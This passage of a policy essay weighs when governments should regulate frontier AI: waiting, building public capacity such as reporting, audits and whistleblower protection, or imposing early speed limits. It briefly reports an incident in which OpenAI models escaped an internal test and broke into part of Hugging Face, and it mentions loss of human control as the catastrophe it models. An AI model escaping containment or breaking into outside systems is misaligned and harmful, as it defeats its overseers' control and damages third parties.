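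The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a good example. Recording companies feared digital tape because people could make copies of copies endlessly without losing quality. The act requires digital audio recorders to contain a control that permits a copy of an original but not a copy of that copy, and makes manufacturers pay a royalty on each device. It covers only machines whose recording function is designed or marketed primarily for copying music. Congress deliberately left out general-purpose computers, and within a few years people were copying music on them. In 1999 a federal appeals court decided that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was outside the act too, because it took its files from a computer's hard drive. The makers of dedicated recorders still had to comply, while most copying moved to machines that the act didn't cover. As late as 2020, another appeals court had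 to rule on the 1992 definition, and decided that it didn't cover hard drives in cars.

If Congress had waited until 1999, it would have known that computers mattered more than tape recorders. But it would have been in a weaker position to regulate them, because tens of millions of households would already have owned computers without any copy control, and the industry would have been ready to fight one.

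California's SB 1047 is a parallel case in AI. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire independent auditors. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. A state agency could have revised the compute threshold from 2027, but the statute fixed the cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

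Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones on many tests, and reported a training cost of $5.6 million, about one eighteenth of the bill's cost threshold. Multiplying six by the model's active parameters (37 billion) and by the pieces of text in its training data (14.8 trillion) gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about one thirtieth of the bill's operations threshold.

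DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million by multiplying the 2.8 million chip-hours of V3's official training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in its technical report that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips, so a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have built V3. But SB 1047 also counted only the computing used in training, at market prices, so the comparison with its threshold is roughly fair.

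It is less clear that the bill would have missed anything dangerous. A threshold at the frontier is useful if it catches the first model with a new ability, and more expensive models could already do much of what V3 did. Dickinson and Frazier expect compute thresholds to fail in the opposite direction, by catching many more models than legislators intended. Both failures can happen together, because growing budgets bring ordinary models over the threshold while better methods let developers build capable ones below it.

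Governments could choose a better variable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that statutes cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a rule would still cover a large developer that changed its methods, but a small company with an efficient method would escape it. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, accepts training compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions that can change with the technology.

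The harm from basing a rule on the wrong variable depends on how long the mistake lasts. In a hypothetical example, a rule will matter for ten years, and legislators have a 60 percent chance of choosing the right variable today. The right rule gains 10 a year and the wrong one loses 5. After one year, everybody can see which variable was right.

| What the government does | Average gain over ten years |
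|---|---|
| Acts now and can never amend the rule | 40 |
| Waits a year, then passes the right rule | 90 |
| Acts now and replaces a wrong rule after two years | 88 |
| Acts now and replaces a wrong rule after one year | 94 |

Acting now is the better choice only if legislators can correct a wrong rule within 20 months. The advantage of waiting also depends on what the government learns during the year. If it learns nothing, makes the same guess it would have made now and cannot amend it later, it gains only 36, less than if it had acted at once.

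Dickinson and Frazier suggest a sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless legislators renew it. They doubt that legislators will use such devices properly, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. This worry is reasonable for statutes but weaker for executive action. President Biden's 2023 order on AI standards, for example, lasted only until January 2025, when his successor rescinded it (Hoover Institution, 2026). The examples of bad early rules also come from people who were looking for them, so they show how such rules fail but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

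### What its holders said after the incidents of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models. Rinehart had asked governments to wait for evidence of where the problems lie, and these events provided it.

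Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, wrote that Mythos had "altered the calculus". He was describing a change in the terms of the debate, which does not amount to abandoning the case for waiting. The article appeared a day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), Thierer again argued against restrictions, this time with Nicholas Thielman. They opposed a bill that would pause AI development indefinitely, create a federal department to control it and impose prison sentences of up to 20 years. They cited a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, which gives some idea of what a mistaken pause could cost. These are strong objections to a ban, but they give little reason to oppose a reporting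 requirement.

In *Containment Failure* (R Street Institute, 2026), their colleague Mark Dalton argues that the break-in was an ordinary security failure. He notes that OpenAI had switched safeguards off for the test, and he recommends better system design and more security professionals on test teams instead of more government oversight bodies. His diagnosis may be right, but he could make it only because OpenAI had published a technical report and let outsiders investigate. Governments can't count on the next company to do the same.

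Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, took a position between the two camps. He said that the law on cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs enforcement and adaptation (Townhall, *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*, 2026). But he had earlier called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents (The New York Sun, *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, 2026).

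Other opponents of heavy regulation had begun to discuss which law to pass. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, responded to Mythos in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He still rejected a licensing agency, because no single body could cover so many kinds of risk, but he thought laissez-faire was unlikely to work either. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw an opening for light-touch legislation that would address the main concerns and survive a presidential veto. At AEI, *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (Howell, 2026) argued that AI leaders should find solutions themselves and not pass the problem to politicians. A few months later, *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) added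 that frontier developers could not be expected to manage the risks alone, and that the industries applying AI needed as much attention.

### Standards, audit access and reporting

The case for waiting is strongest for technical standards, because they involve the sort of choices that legislators tend to get wrong. A test for dangerous abilities may suit this year's models and miss what matters in the next ones. A mandatory standard can also spread far beyond the place that adopted it. Dickinson and Frazier cite a California rule on the flammability of furniture fabric, which became a national standard in practice and brought flame retardants into American homes before people understood their health harms. A government that waits to make a test mandatory can still pay for the research behind it.

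For audit access, the argument supports delaying the duty on companies but not the public spending. Dickinson and Frazier warn that audits give only the appearance of oversight if the government hasn't paid for people who can evaluate them. They compare audits to environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each, with little information on whether they are worth it. They propose a sunrise clause, under which a duty begins only once the agency has shown that it can do the work. But an agency won't acquire that ability by waiting, so the duty will never begin unless somebody pays for the experts first. A law can also avoid much of the wrong-variable problem by granting access and letting the auditors choose the tests.

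The case for waiting is weakest for reporting requirements. A badly chosen reporting threshold produces useless filings or misses important ones, but it doesn't stop anyone from building anything, and the filings may show that the threshold is wrong. Rinehart makes a significant concession when he writes that for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, "detection is more important than prevention". He doesn't say who should do the detecting, and the remark doesn't commit him to compute reporting. But anyone who accepts it needs some way to detect danger inside a handful of private companies, and existing law mostly acts after the damage. They would then agree with supporters of a reporting office that government should look, and disagree only about whether voluntary disclosure is enough and what a report should contain.

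Reporting rules can also lock in the wrong variable. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. But it did not report an earlier incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public software library. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that part of the reason may be legal uncertainty about the scope of the duty, which depends on one definition. This is a drafting fault, and regulators could discover it only because the reporting duty already existed.

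A better objection from supporters of waiting is that a reporting duty could grow into a licensing requirement. An office with a list of every large training run has most of what it needs to license those runs, and Dickinson and Frazier want any new rule to guard against this kind of expansion. A developer that expects it may act now as if it already needed a licence. Legislators could reduce this fear by limiting in the statute how officials may use the reports, although a later legislature could remove the limit.

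### What the position has to assume

Waiting is the best policy only if delay does little harm. Rinehart responds to people who say the risks are too high by arguing that regulators already have robust tools. That argument works for harms that a court can compensate, such as a biased loan decision, but not for a disaster that kills many people or leaves nobody able to pay. Competition between developers can also make each month of delay more harmful.

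The case for waiting also depends on useful information arriving without public effort. Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026) endorses a proposal to "do nothing about AI" and expects that policymakers will be able to choose better-targeted measures as data accumulate. That is plausible for jobs and prices, which public agencies already measure, but less so for events inside AI companies. The public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face because the company noticed it and chose to disclose it. OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that US law required neither company to report. The think tank CNAS (2025) expects voluntary sharing with the federal government to become less adequate as the costs of transparency rise.

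Finally, the government must be able to act in time once it knows enough. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both obtained the government's approval before the wide release of their latest models, which would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Officials can evidently move fast when they are alarmed, but the article also describes a scramble that some experts thought avoidable. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) concluded that the United States still had no reliable way to measure frontier risk, no agreed process for acting on it and no institution built to do either. Without these, the government can't check whether a warning is true before reacting to it.

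## The case for building public capacity now and deciding on restrictions later

Waiting keeps a government's options open only if it will be able to act once it decides to. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock, legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, argue that governments can't yet regulate very powerful AI competently. They think governments should spend heavily on building that ability and, until they have it, hold off on rules that limit what developers may build or release.

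Rinehart sees flexibility as something a regulator already has and uses up by making a rule. But a regulator with no experts and no information has few real choices to preserve. Winter and Bullock would instead have the government pay for its option by hiring staff, collecting reports and testing models before anyone knows whether the country will need them.

### Four assumptions about powerful AI

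The argument rests on four assumptions. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them. Their military importance will lead governments to oversee them in some way. The institutions needed to oversee them well take years to build.

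If all this is true, a government that doesn't prepare will still end up regulating, but in a hurry and without knowing much. Winter and Bullock fear that its rules would be harsher than necessary, or would hurt companies without protecting the public. Since nobody can tell which rules the country will need, they would have the government spend money on things that are useful under almost any rules, such as expert staff and reliable information.

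They don't try to show that transformative AI is coming, and they accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if progress stalled. Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, extends the period from ten years to about 15. The value of starting now depends on when transformative AI arrives. If an institute takes four years to build and transformative AI arrives in two, the institute will be late even if work starts today. A government could wait 30 years if transformative AI is 40 years away, and then hire people who know the technology of the time.

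Winter and Bullock expect governments to get involved in AI, by analogy with nuclear technology. They accept that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused many deaths by leaving people to breathe polluted air, but hardly anybody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. They conclude that people who want to leave AI entirely to the market must tacitly doubt that it will become very powerful. This is a fair reply to someone who opposes all oversight, but Rinehart and Thierer both accept existing law and some targeted additions to it. They disagree with Winter and Bullock mainly about whether to pay for preparation before a specific problem has appeared.

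Winter and Bullock argue that strict limits have no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe, so people who want them now should support reporting and audits in the meantime. They wrote this before the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have changed what is politically possible. They also assume that a modest law doesn't make a stricter one less likely, but legislators who have just passed a reporting duty may feel that they have dealt with the problem.

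### Which measures come first

Winter and Bullock first distinguish transparency requirements, under which developers publish information, from reporting requirements, under which developers give it to a government office in confidence. Publication lets universities and independent researchers study the material at no public expense, but a company can't publish its trade secrets without helping its competitors. A confidential report can include them, as long as the office keeps them safe. California and New York mainly require developers to publish safety policies like those they were already publishing voluntarily. The EU's code of practice calls for more, including a report on how each model complies with the developer's safety framework.

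Audits come next, to check whether a developer's safety policy is adequate and whether the developer follows it. Winter and Bullock differ from Dickinson and Frazier, who would delay a duty until the agency has shown that it can do the work. Winter and Bullock expect officials to learn by handling reports on today's models, before the information becomes critical. Their order is better if beginners' mistakes do little harm. Misunderstanding a report on a training run probably does little, but letting a thief read how a company guards its model weights may do a great deal. An agency could therefore start by asking for the size and date of training runs, and ask about security only after it has shown that it can protect the answers.

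Whistleblower protection would bring in information that companies leave out of their reports. California protects most employees who report a violation of the law. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, extends protection to disclosures about catastrophic risks, but only by employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks. An engineer on another team who discovers something dangerous but legal has much weaker protection. Winter and Bullock give Mythos as an example, because it would probably have been legal to release a model with its hacking abilities to the public without warning. They support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers even if nobody has broken a law. American railway workers already have similar protection.

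They would also pay for government tests of models, subsidise independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research, and write voluntary security standards that companies would have to meet to win federal contracts. An agency would decide which models count as "frontier" and update that definition over time.

Flexible definitions create uncertainty for companies. Early versions of California's SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed cost threshold to assure start-ups that the bill would never apply to them. The threshold would have made the bill outdated, but it also gave investors that assurance. An agency that can change its definition every year cannot do the same, and Pindyck's work suggests that some investors will wait to see what it does. Winter and Bullock also mention if-then rules, which take effect only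 when a specified event occurs. These could reduce the uncertainty because companies would know in advance what would trigger a new duty.

Winter and Bullock oppose some deregulation for the same reason. In 2025 Congress considered a ban on state AI laws, originally set to last ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress passes few laws, only 27 in 2023, so Winter and Bullock expected that it would neither reverse such a ban nor replace the state laws with federal ones. They would let Congress override state laws only once it has decided what federal policy should be.

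### How much work is a report?

In LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would reduce risk with a negligible effect on innovation. LawAI's announcement of the essay makes the slightly weaker claim that they would not significantly hinder innovation. The essay's main example is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024 but never put into force. A preview copy dated 20 April 2026 describes the total burden as about five companies each sending BIS one email every few months.

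BIS asked for more than that in its proposal (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would have had to report its large training runs and computing clusters, including those it planned for the next six months. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), BIS would then have sent the company questions about the security of the training process, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. These included tests of whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, find flaws in software or copy itself. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

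BIS estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies, or 333 hours each. That is 83 hours per quarterly report, about two weeks' work for one person. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and concluded that the estimate was too low. A report would need contributions from the staff who run the computers, those who build and test the models, the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) went further, objecting that BIS "vastly underestimates" the work. Both organisations represent companies with an interest in less reporting, and neither offered its own figure. But some companies had already completed a mandatory BIS survey on the same subjects in January 2024, so the industry had some relevant experience.

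Suppose the true figure is ten times the official one and staff time costs $200 an hour, a rate invented for illustration. Each company would then spend about $670,000 a year, less than 1 percent of the cost of a single $100 million training run. Compliance would therefore take much more work than sending one email, but Winter and Bullock are right that a frontier developer could easily afford it. It would be harder for a small laboratory or an open-source project with no compliance staff. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that the rule could burden open-source projects disproportionately because they don't have a conventional owner who can file for them.

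Winter and Bullock report that none of the AI companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the requirements and to how often companies would report. The trade associations also concentrated on frequency. SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, was concerned about the burden of quarterly reports, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted annual ones, and CCIA would have accepted one or two a year. BIS could probably have agreed to two a year without losing much. Each report would have covered plans for the next six months, so two a year would still have revealed most large training runs before they began. With only one, a company could have planned and finished a run between reports.

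A leak of the reports could cost a company far more than the paperwork. Winter and Bullock's "one email" might have contained the security arrangements for some of the most valuable software in the world. CCIA pointed out that BIS meant to receive the reports by email, and asked for a safer method and a description of how the bureau would protect them.

The work could also grow. In its comment on the new reporting requirements, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports and set up a registry of AI chips (Chaudhry 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*). ITIF wanted BIS to replace the compute threshold with one based on a model's performance. That might identify dangerous models more accurately, but companies would have to test many more models to find out whether the rule applied. They would also know only after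 training, whereas a compute threshold lets the government learn about a model before it exists.

No comparable estimate supports the claim for audits. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are more burdensome than reports but call the burden fairly minimal if the rules are well designed, and they note that some leading AI companies have asked for audit requirements. Those requests show that the companies expect to cope with audits, but not that audits are cheap, since a company that can afford them may welcome a requirement that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

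### Can a measure be worthwhile if it will probably be wasted?

Winter and Bullock urge governments to spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation, according to the published essay as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 456*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The preview copy had "almost unlimited" instead of "extraordinary". In that copy, they also argued that even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money for a measure will be wasted, a 5 percent chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

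A measure that costs $100 million and has a 5 percent chance of success breaks even if success is worth $2 billion. Its expected return is a thousand times its cost if success is worth $2 trillion. Suppose the difference between a good and a bad transition to transformative AI is worth $100 trillion, very roughly what the world produces in a year. The measure then breaks even if success raises the chance of a good transition by 0.002 percentage points, and it earns the thousandfold return if success raises that chance by 2 percentage points. The smaller increase is easy to believe, but 2 percentage points is a lot to expect from a reporting office, though perhaps not from a whole system of testing and oversight.

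High stakes also weaken the argument for waiting. Suppose a government could learn in a year, for free, whether the measure would be wasted. Waiting could save it at most $100 million. If success is worth $2 trillion, waiting is better only if the chance that a year's delay will forfeit the benefit is below about one in a thousand. Waiting was valuable in Pindyck's example of a $2 billion clean-up policy because the cost was close to the expected benefit. The option value of not spending the money is relatively small when the cost is a tiny fraction of the expected benefit.

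But the calculation includes only success and waste, and a measure can also do harm. If a $100 million measure has a 5 percent chance of gaining $2 trillion and a 5 percent chance of losing as much, its expected value is a loss of $100 million. As the stakes rise, the budget matters less and the result depends more on whether the measure is more likely to help than to harm. A reporting office could do great harm if a hostile government stole its files and used them to steal a powerful model. Winter and Bullock do warn governments about counterproductive measures. They also use similar reasoning against strict limits on AI, arguing that a small chance of catastrophe doesn't settle the question because powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Their own proposals likewise have to be judged by their possible harms as well as their benefits.

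A measure that doesn't work may also do harm if it reassures investors. In the earlier example of an AI disaster, outsiders lost the whole gain from a public measure if AI development grew by 25 percent. If the measure has only a 5 percent chance of reducing the danger, but attracts the same extra development whether it works or not, growth of about 1 percent would cancel the expected gain. This is a serious problem for a public certificate of safety, which investors and customers will notice. It hardly affects whistleblower protection or the recruitment of government experts, since few people will invest in AI because of either.

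### Experts, budgets and votes

The calculation also counts only the money a measure uses. Suppose an agency has ten people who can evaluate advanced models, and two projects that would each occupy all of them for a year. The projects would be equally valuable if they succeeded, but the first has a 5 percent chance of success and the second has a 20 percent chance. The expected benefit of each may be at least a thousand times what the staff are paid. The agency should still reject the first, because the second has four times the expected benefit. A cost-benefit test doesn't help an agency choose between proposals when nearly all of them pass.

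Winter and Bullock know that experts are scarce and consider recruitment the most important part of the programme. Companies can offer many times a government salary, and Bullock mentions pay packages from Meta worth at least a billion dollars. American hiring procedures are slow and outdated. EU recruitment is also slow, and there is political pressure to hire people from every member state. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the danger that Europe will regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules in the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*.

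Britain has gone furthest. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) receives about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American economy is roughly eight times larger, so Britain spends about 80 times as much relative to GDP. Bullock takes the British institute's early successes as evidence that investing in talent works. Yet Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far less than a rational government would. They don't say how much would be enough, and the principle that money hardly matters gives a finance ministry no limit. Under the rule from the levee model, a government should keep spending until the next million prevents only a million in expected losses, though in practice it may run out of suitable people first.

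Some of the people a public institute hires already work on safety elsewhere. Under two prime ministers, the British institute has treated hiring researchers from frontier laboratories as a measure of its success. When it hires someone who worked on making models more capable, the public gains an expert and development slows slightly. The public gains less from hiring someone who tested models for danger, because the developer loses a tester.

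Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of experts whom the government could call on quickly in an emergency and who would otherwise keep their private jobs. In the levee model, this would make later expansion cheaper, so the government could begin with a smaller permanent staff. But many of the reservists would work for the companies whose models they had to judge.

Political capital is scarce too. If Congress passes a few dozen laws in a year, an AI bill competes with bills on every other subject, and a hard fight over one AI measure may leave no time for the next. Winter and Bullock say the first step on testing should be to establish CAISI in statute, widen its remit and increase its funding. Many of their other measures depend on that step, because a government without competent staff can't make much use of reports or supervise auditors.

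### The danger of a more capable government

A government that can regulate well may start to regulate too much. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving officials a hammer and watching them "hallucinate nails". They reply that most of their measures don't give officials power to command anyone, and that Congress and the White House can restrain an overzealous agency. Bullock adds that companies may welcome a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. Clark agrees with all the recommendations but doubts the first reply, warning that a determined government can turn an authority into something much more forceful than its drafters imagined.

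The White House is a doubtful safeguard, as Winter and Bullock partly acknowledge. They discuss a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), in which the government appeared to be using emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Their programme therefore excludes any expansion of the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence. Yet BIS based its reporting rule, which they cite as a model of a light burden, on that same act, and some conservatives objected at the time. A separate statute that required reports and gave officials no other powers would fit the argument better.

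Speed can also conflict with democratic control. An agency could respond faster if it didn't have to publish a draft rule and invite comments, but Winter and Bullock recognise that this would shut out the public. It would also deprive the agency of information. Because BIS had to invite comments, it heard that its estimate of 333 hours was probably too low and that email was a poor way to collect secrets.

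One proposal aimed directly at abuse by officials is for governments to test whether AI systems refuse illegal orders, and for the law to forbid officials to use systems that fail. This would make it harder for a future government to use obedient AI systems against its citizens, provided the testers were independent of the people giving the orders.

Winter and Bullock conclude that private governance would still require public capacity. Dean Ball has proposed a system of private regulators, and so have Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. In both plans, private bodies oversee AI companies, and a public office decides which of those bodies are fit to do it. That office would need experts who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

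*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to Ball on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that people still discuss AI as a single thing to govern, without asking where each risk arises. Distinguishing between risks also matters for timing. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* responds to a commentator who expects AI to change the labour market slowly but to become dangerous quickly in hacking and biology, and who would let the government restrict what companies release. The essay sets out the drawbacks of such measures. But if the commentator is right about these speeds, a government can follow employment through its ordinary statistics, while it needs people who can test models for hacking and biological risks before the models are released.

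Winter and Bullock's programme would help with both, but expertise in one field doesn't transfer easily to another. A specialist in software flaws can't judge whether a model would help somebody grow a dangerous virus. A government with limited staff has to choose which teams to build first, and the case is strongest for teams that work on the fastest-moving dangers. It also has to decide what those teams would need to find before it restricted a model. Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules but don't say what the conditions should be.

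## The case for binding limits before the harm is understood

Public capacity does not restrict anyone until a government uses it. Winter and Bullock would delay restrictions until governments know enough to write good ones. The opposing view is that proof of the danger may come from an irreversible disaster, so governments should slow the development or use of AI while the danger is still uncertain.

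This argument relies on option value, as the case for waiting does, but applies it to the developer's decision. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the irreversible act was developing a tract of wild land. Here the analogous act is building or releasing a dangerous model, and a temporary limit keeps open the choice to do so later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 90 percent chance of being safe and benefiting society by 200, and a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Releasing it now gains 80 on average. If a year of research would reveal whether the model is safe, and the delay would reduce the gain to 190, waiting gains 171 on average. A developer that bore none of the loss would gain 180 on average by releasing the model at once, so it would not wait unless the law required it to.

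If the research would reveal nothing, releasing the model a year late gains 71, less than releasing it now. An early limit is therefore worthwhile only if it provides information or protection, and economic models of such limits differ mainly in how the limit does this.

### Slower adoption while society learns

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied how fast an economy should adopt a technology like generative AI, which could speed up growth but may do great damage. In their model, the economy has many sectors, society learns about the risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) expresses this rule as a damage threshold, so that sectors where the technology could do little harm adopt it first. The threshold depends on society's beliefs about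 the danger and on how much more productive the new technology is than the old one.

If a technology's possible damage is large and proportional to its productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Suppose using a technology this year gains 4, but there is a 1 percent chance that it proves harmful and that society can't get rid of it. The damage would start at 10 a year and grow with the technology's productivity. With a discount rate of 5 percent and growth of 1 percent, the damage has a present value of 250. The expected loss is then 2.5, which is less than the gain, so society should use the technology now. With growth of 3 percent, the present value is 500 and the expected loss is 5, so society should wait.

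Firms adopt AI too quickly when they don't bear all the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman found that a measure applied equally to every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they tentatively favour taxing machine learning and restricting its use in particular sectors.

Their result depends on passive learning and tends to reverse if society learns about harms mainly through use. Gans (2024) found in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that learning through use generally favours faster adoption. The model also concerns the use of AI throughout the economy, but some harms begin during testing. A ban on AI in power stations, for example, would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside a developer's own test.

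### A speed limit for a regulator who knows less than the developer

Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, and they may gain more than society does from success or lose less from failure. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for rules that work tolerably well whatever the developer has learned. They worry most about what they call weak optimism. If the danger is a rare disaster, each month without one makes a developer slightly more confident, just enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. In the worst case, a simple tax on research lets development continue until the expected harm is enormous, which a fixed upper limit on development would prevent.

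In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a developer learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The developer chooses how far to scale up, can't later scale down, and knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator works out how fast she would expand the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. She makes that path a cap, which she adjusts as she learns more. Below the cap, the developer may do as it likes and pays no tax.

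Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no scheme of taxes or limits gives a better worst-case guarantee than this adaptive speed limit. Because the developer may know nothing the regulator doesn't, no scheme can guarantee more than the regulator's own plan would achieve. In every other case, the developer stays below the limit only if it has bad news or wants to see whether bad news will come. Since the developer is less cautious than society, any reason that makes it slow down is also good enough for society.

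The speed limit also avoids time inconsistency, where a government later has an incentive to depart from the plan that was best when announced. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only scheme that provides the best guarantee and never gives a government reason to abandon it. This matters to investors, who hold back when they expect a rule to change for political reasons. They would still have to accept a cap that moves with the evidence.

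A rule that performs well in the worst case may not perform well on average, so a regulator who thinks the worst case very unlikely may prefer a looser one. The model also assumes that she can observe how far each developer has scaled up. Most importantly, the cap responds only to what the regulator herself learns. If she has no experts, it may stay low long after developers have good evidence that the technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) point out the importance of regulatory expertise. Early limits therefore require the same staff that Winter and Bullock want governments to hire.

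Waiting may also give researchers time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if the regulator plans for this, but they don't estimate how much time the researchers would need.

### Proposals to pace frontier development

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace AI development. That August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed American regulation, mainly to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe.

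The proposals include a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. Alternatively, companies could continue development but reserve minimum shares of compute for other purposes, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The government could also require companies to use older models, perhaps nine months behind the newest, for their own AI research, which would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. Or it could cap the risk that each company creates, for example at 1 percent a month, and independent assessors would judge whether the company complies.

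Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can keep the two promises in such plans, to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe and to meet a deadline for AI progress. The deadline is meant to keep a foreign rival from overtaking a country that slows down. Both promises depend on how much protection a month of safety research produces, which nobody has measured.

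### A ceiling on hazard and a limit on delay

In Gan's model, a developer divides its compute among customers, capability research, which makes models stronger, and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Its total compute doubles every six months. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it is better than top human experts at nearly all mental work. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

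Hazard depends on F, the capability of the newest model, and on S, the stock of safety knowledge:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the monthly danger of operating a model with capability F, which continues even if development stops. k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger model, so it disappears during a pause. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Knowledge gained from an early model also reduces the danger from later ones.

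Gan takes most of the important figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Gan set it so that, at the assumed productivity of safety research, a developer that slowed down just enough to comply would use up the full 12 months of allowed delay. The tension between the ceiling and the deadline is therefore partly a result of how Gan set the ceiling.

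Without safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a catastrophe hazard of 2.82 a month. A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1, and at this rate a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. This hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. If the developer used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. Diminishing returns limit how much extra compute can speed this up, since 20 times the usual share produces knowledge only 2.7 times as fast.

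The developer therefore needs at least 17.2 months of safety work. It has 30 months (18 of takeoff plus 12 of permitted delay), but it also has to develop the models in that time. If safety research were only 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the safety work would take all 30 months and leave no compute for development. If a government can't rule out productivity below this level, no policy can guarantee both promises.

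### Learning first and catching up later

Gan uses the growth of compute to find a policy that keeps both promises. The developer spends the first 12 months on safety research alone. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can repeat the original development path, with every advance exactly a year late, using 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. It uses the other 87.5 percent for safety research until month 30.

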